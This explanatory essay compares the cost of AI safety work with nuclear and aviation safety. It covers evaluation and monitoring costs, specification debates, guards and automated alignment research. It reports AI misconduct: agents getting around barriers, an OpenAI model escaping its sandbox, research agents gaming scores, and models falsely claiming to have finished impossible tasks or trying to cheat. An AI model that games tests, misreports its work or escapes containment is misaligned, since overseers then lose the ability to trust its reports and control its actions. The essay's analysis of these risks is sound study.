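In their announcements, the companies describe safety work in days, engineers and shares of computing, but not in dollars. Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches' summary of the warning gives no figure for the risk.

Company disclosures allow a rough estimate of what some of the work cost. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had finished by early summer. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and the work took three months, the total was about $19 million, very little for a company that raised $81 billion from its share sale in November. But product teams also stopped developing most new features during the effort, and the lost sales may have exceeded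 the cost of the engineers.

Computing is probably a larger expense. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the inference it covers, or $200 million for each $1 billion. OpenAI's August announcement does not give the amount of inference monitored, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost. They also cannot tell whether the percentage is rising or falling, because the company has published only one estimate. To plot a learning curve for AI safety, outsiders would need the same cost figures for several successive models and a record of the tests and safeguards required for each.

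## Whether the nuclear pattern carries over to AI

No one can yet plot a learning curve for AI safety, but we can check whether AI shares the conditions that made reactor safety so expensive. American utilities paid for most safeguards again at every plant, kept ordering different designs and often had to change finished work to meet new requirements. Aircraft makers also faced strict rules, but under different conditions, and flying became safer and cheaper.

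| | Reactors | Airliners | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a company pay for a safeguard once or for every unit? | Mostly for every plant | Certification once per design, equipment for every aircraft | Evaluation once per model, monitoring for every query |
| Is the design stable? | Rarely in the United States, more often in South Korea | Mostly, with gradual changes | No, companies often replace models within months |
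| Can a fix reach every copy? | Slowly, through retrofits | Yes, over months or years | Almost at once on the company's own servers, but not in downloaded copies |
| Do builders share safety knowledge? | Yes, through regulators and peer review | Yes, through accident investigations | Partly, and mostly by choice |
| Can engineers specify and test safety? | Largely | Largely, though requirements can be wrong | Only for narrow tasks |
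| Do adversaries adapt? | Rarely | Rarely | Constantly |
| Can companies automate the checks? | Some of them | Many software tests | Many, where the right answer is clear |

AI has a clear advantage over reactors because repairs can spread faster and computers can do more of the checking. But AI designs change faster, their safety is harder to test, and people keep looking for ways around their safeguards.

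### Spreading the cost of an evaluation

Suppose a company spends $10 million evaluating a model that goes on to answer 100 billion queries. The evaluation adds one cent to the cost of every hundred queries. A utility cannot spread the cost of a containment building across many reactors. It can reuse the drawings, but every reactor needs its own steel and concrete.

Other safeguards have to run on live traffic, so their total cost grows with use. The examples below assume that answering a query costs one cent.

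| Safeguard | Cost for 100 billion queries | Cost per query | Cost per query if use doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation before release | $10 million | $0.0001 | $0.00005 |
| Staff review of one query in 10,000, at $5 each | $50 million | $0.0005 | $0.0005 |
| Automatic monitoring that adds 20% to computing | $200 million | $0.002 | $0.002 |

The 20% is OpenAI's estimate for monitoring its agents. A filter that cost about 1%, like Anthropic's, would come to $10 million, the same as the evaluation. Wider use of the model alone neither lowers nor raises costs like these. Negative learning would occur only if companies added checks to each query faster than engineers made the checks cheaper.

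Delay can cost more than any of these safeguards. If a new model would earn $2 billion a year more than the old one, holding it back for six weeks costs about $230 million, or 23 times as much as the evaluation. (The loss is smaller if customers simply wait.)

A company also has to repeat its evaluations for each new model. Releasing four models a year instead of one, with the same total number of queries, would raise the cost of evaluation from $0.0001 to $0.0004 per query, still very little. The cost would rise more if evaluations kept growing faster than usage. If each model needs three times as much evaluation as the last but answers only twice as many queries, the cost per query rises by 50% from one model to the next. Ten such steps would raise it from $0.0001 to $0.0058, more than half the cost of answering the query. Companies publish too little about their spending to show whether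 anything like this is happening.

A model's developer cannot do all the safety work itself. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that a general-purpose model has no fixed setting. The businesses that build products with it therefore have to work out what could go wrong in each product. If the developer's evaluation costs $10 million and 10,000 businesses each spend $100,000 on this work, the businesses together spend $1 billion, a hundred times as much as the developer.

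Skipping this work can be dangerous. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first.

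Narayanan and Kapoor also use self-driving cars to show how safety can slow learning. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand their time on real roads only a little with each round of improvements. In the two-factor model, a requirement that limits real-world use in this way raises costs by slowing the growth of production knowledge, even if it adds no other work.

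### Repairs and attackers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can update a filter for every user at once, whereas retrofitting reactors could mean cutting into finished walls, one plant at a time. Fast updates therefore avoid much of the expense that late safety requirements caused in the 1970s. They do not help with models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards.

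Identical copies can also fail together, as EDF found when it had to replace reactor lids across whole series. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. If a company can send a repair to every copy in an hour, a faulty repair can break them all just as quickly, so the company still has to test its repairs carefully.

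Some AI hazards adapt to safeguards, unlike the earthquakes and worn valves that engineers protect a reactor against. People who want to misuse a model try another method when one stops working, and during 2026 AI agents also found ways around barriers that their developers had thought secure. South Korea and China could start with a list of hazards that other countries had already discovered. An AI company can start with such a list too, but attackers will keep adding to it.

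Cybersecurity is a closer comparison in this respect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the continuing duty of developers in that field to watch for new weaknesses and patch them. The cost of that duty lasts as long as the product does.

Kierans and colleagues nevertheless expect better safety records to save AI companies money. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that well-documented safety management could reduce a nuclear operator's legal liability and make insurance easier to get. They also argue that aviation's strict paperwork has not stifled innovation. The savings are plausible, but Kierans and colleagues have no cost figures for AI. The 737 MAX casts doubt on the aviation claim, because certification and training rules were part of the reason Boeing modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one.

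### Learning from competitors

Bhardwaj writes in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are "hostages of one another" because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow. Nuclear companies were in a similar position after Three Mile Island, when an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They responded by creating INPO, the institute through which they inspect one another's plants.

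David Victor of the University of California, San Diego, wants AI companies to build an organization like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), he credits INPO with making reactors both safer and more profitable. He sits on its advisory board, so he is not a neutral judge, but the fall in unplanned outages after 1979 fits his account. He separates learning about new risks, which is INPO's job, from punishing companies that break rules, though people often combine the two under the word "regulation".

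Victor expects AI companies to be reluctant to lend out their best engineers or reveal their methods. Utilities had less to lose, because most had regional monopolies in 1979 and did not lose customers by helping another plant. But a handful of companies control most of the leading AI models, so a small group could cover much of the risk.

Sharing safety knowledge can raise costs at first. For example, OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records and stop some of its tests. But a company that learns from a competitor's accident may avoid the cost of a similar one.

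### Can anyone specify a safe AI?

Spending on evaluations makes sense only if they can show whether a model is safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has been optimistic that they can. In social media posts from 2021 and 2022, he argued that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. He pictured hundreds of pages of specifications that set out how a system should behave in each use and how much error to accept. AI safety would then resemble aircraft software certification, a slow and expensive process that companies know how to carry out.

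Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, disagrees in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what a capable person can. Some of Byrnes's former colleagues built a component for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere, and it worked the first time. They knew exactly what it had to do and in what conditions. They could predict its performance from its parts, and they checked those predictions against measurements from many different tests.

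AGI would have no such specification. Byrnes imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. Much of AGI's value would come from doing work that nobody knows how to specify in advance.

A developer could list what the AGI must never do, such as break the law. Byrnes argues that an AGI which follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it reliably follows their spirit, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough. Nobody knows how to guarantee either kind of obedience.

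Byrnes still thinks that AGI needs this kind of engineering, because the first AGI with a chance to take control has to behave well without a rehearsal. He and Achiam disagree more about whether the necessary science exists than about how careful developers should be. Safety could get cheaper with practice if Achiam is right that it requires a large amount of fairly familiar work. But if Byrnes is right, companies could spend any amount on today's methods without getting the confidence they need.

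One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, which grow as the models improve. OpenAI did trim its own in October 2026. Another reader suggested making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may still crash in cold rain. His reply is convincing for AGI that would transform the world around it, but less so for a chatbot that answers similar questions every day.

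Engineers count reliability in "nines", so 99.9% is three nines. A reader who had worked on large cloud systems wrote that beyond about three nines, each extra one costs far more money than the one before and means giving up far more features and speed.

Growth in use can force a company to keep adding nines, much as Komanoff argued that a larger fleet needed safer reactors. At four nines, 100 billion queries produce 10 million failures. If use grows tenfold and the public will not accept more failures in total, the model needs a fifth nine. The cost of safety is then spread over ten times as many queries, so the cost per query rises only if total safety spending grows more than tenfold.

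Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in aircraft and other critical systems, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They divide safety engineering into eight steps, from describing a system's surroundings and listing its hazards to checking the finished product and arguing that it is safe. They argue that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check a system against its specification, and that the fatal mistakes were in the requirements, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

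AI systems have no fixed setting, so developers cannot list all the hazards, and they do not understand learned behaviour well enough to check it against a specification. They rely instead on methods such as *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give "very low confidence", and they do not expect more effort to be enough, because critical systems need different methods from everyday ones.

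Testing alone can give stronger evidence of safety for AI than for aircraft, because a computer can run so many tests. A developer that sees no failures in 3 billion random trials can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. At one cent each, the trials would cost $30 million. One aircraft would need more than 340,000 years to fly 3 billion hours. But the test result is valid only if the trials resemble real use and the developer can recognise every failure, and Byrnes doubts that these conditions hold.

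Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the model with *guards*, simpler devices that block unsafe actions. Similarly, a reactor's protection system monitors only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Guards could be a fairly cheap solution where danger is easy to recognise, as when an agent tries to open a forbidden internet connection. They are much less useful against a convincing but wrong medical answer. They can also create hazards, just as a fire suppression system can fail or go off at the wrong time.

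### Two warnings from nuclear power

People who oppose strict AI rules and people who fear weak ones both cite the history of nuclear power. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* quotes a claim that regulations raised the cost of nuclear energy ninefold and that the country then approved no new plants for 30 years. The article warns that proposals to halt AI data centre construction would give China a similar advantage.

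A ninefold rise is close to the tenfold increase that Liu and colleagues found in American construction costs between the 1960s and the 2000s, but the tenfold figure includes every cause, and nobody has shown that safety rules account for most of it. A ban on new data centres is also a poor comparison for safety rules, because it limits how much computing capacity companies can build but doesn't require any model to be safer. The history of reactors better supports the narrower warning that repeatedly changing the rules during construction can be very expensive.

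Researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS draw a different lesson in a 2025 essay for Just Security, arguing that a serious AI accident could turn the public against the technology and lead to much harsher rules. They cite statistical work linking Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and Chernobyl to a fall of more than 90% in countries' likelihood of building plants. To avoid a similar reaction, they want the government to keep its AI testing experts, collect incident reports and prepare for emergencies, without imposing heavy regulation.

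The 72% probably overstates the effect of the accident, because American reactor costs were already rising and demand for electricity was already growing more slowly.

Both warnings could be right, because early safety work and a late reaction to an accident both cost money. Suppose extra precautions cost the industry $1 billion a year, and the response to a major accident would cost it $50 billion. Counting only the industry's costs, the precautions are worthwhile if they reduce the yearly chance of such an accident by more than two percentage points. Counting harm to the public as well would lower that threshold. The dispute is largely about how much the precautions would reduce the risk, which nobody can measure yet.

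Some people want AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's caution directly. A former OpenAI safety lead called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before the release of leading models, according to *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026). Such planning is costly for an AI company if it delays a release. Redundancy may be cheaper, but extra copies of the same model would add little protection because they share the same faults.

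### When AI does the checking

Welders, inspectors and engineers did most of the safety work on reactors, and their time became one of the main costs. AI can do some of its own safety work, which is the best reason to expect its costs to follow a different pattern.

*Formal verification* is the clearest case where AI could lower the cost of safety work. It means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, instead of testing a sample. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make this much cheaper, so that companies can afford to verify far more software. A small, trusted program can check each proof, and if it rejects every bad one, it does not matter how often the AI makes mistakes.

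A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and nobody can write a specification for everything a language model should do. Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox that contains it, but they may not cover how people configure that software. In September 2026, an OpenAI model escaped through a mistake in the network settings.

AI agents can also do research on making models safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude agents ten known problems, including deception and agreeing with users' mistakes. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and started again, for up to two days. Their top-scoring methods improved the models on all ten problems, even in tests the agents had never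 seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, excluding the computing used to train the models, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not see their results and try again.

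People still had to choose good tests. When the agents worked towards a single test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Some agents also cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of runs in which they detected cheating.

Much safety work has no score to aim for. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Somebody has to judge whether a model that does well in a test will also behave well in the world, and people are often poor at this. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice.

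The agents' mistakes may also be common-cause failures. If three safety studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it about once in a thousand times. If half of each study's misses come from an assumption that all three share, they will all miss it about once in 20 times. Copies of one AI model have the same training and are likely to share many assumptions, so a hundred studies by them may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent studies.

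Choices about which research to pursue are also hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientific fields have held on to mistaken ideas, such as the ether that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, but a mistake about AI safety could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the mistake.

An agent may also report work it has not done. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. The rates are probably lower in real research, where most tasks are possible, but this behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. Many of the errors are still fairly easy to catch if somebody looks for them.

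If people have to check the agents' work, the reviewers' time soon becomes the main expense. At the rates that Chen and colleagues paid, ten hours of an agent's work cost $40, and one hour of a researcher's time to review it costs $150. With review, each hour of agent work therefore costs $19 instead of $4. Even if the agents became free, the total would fall by only about a fifth.
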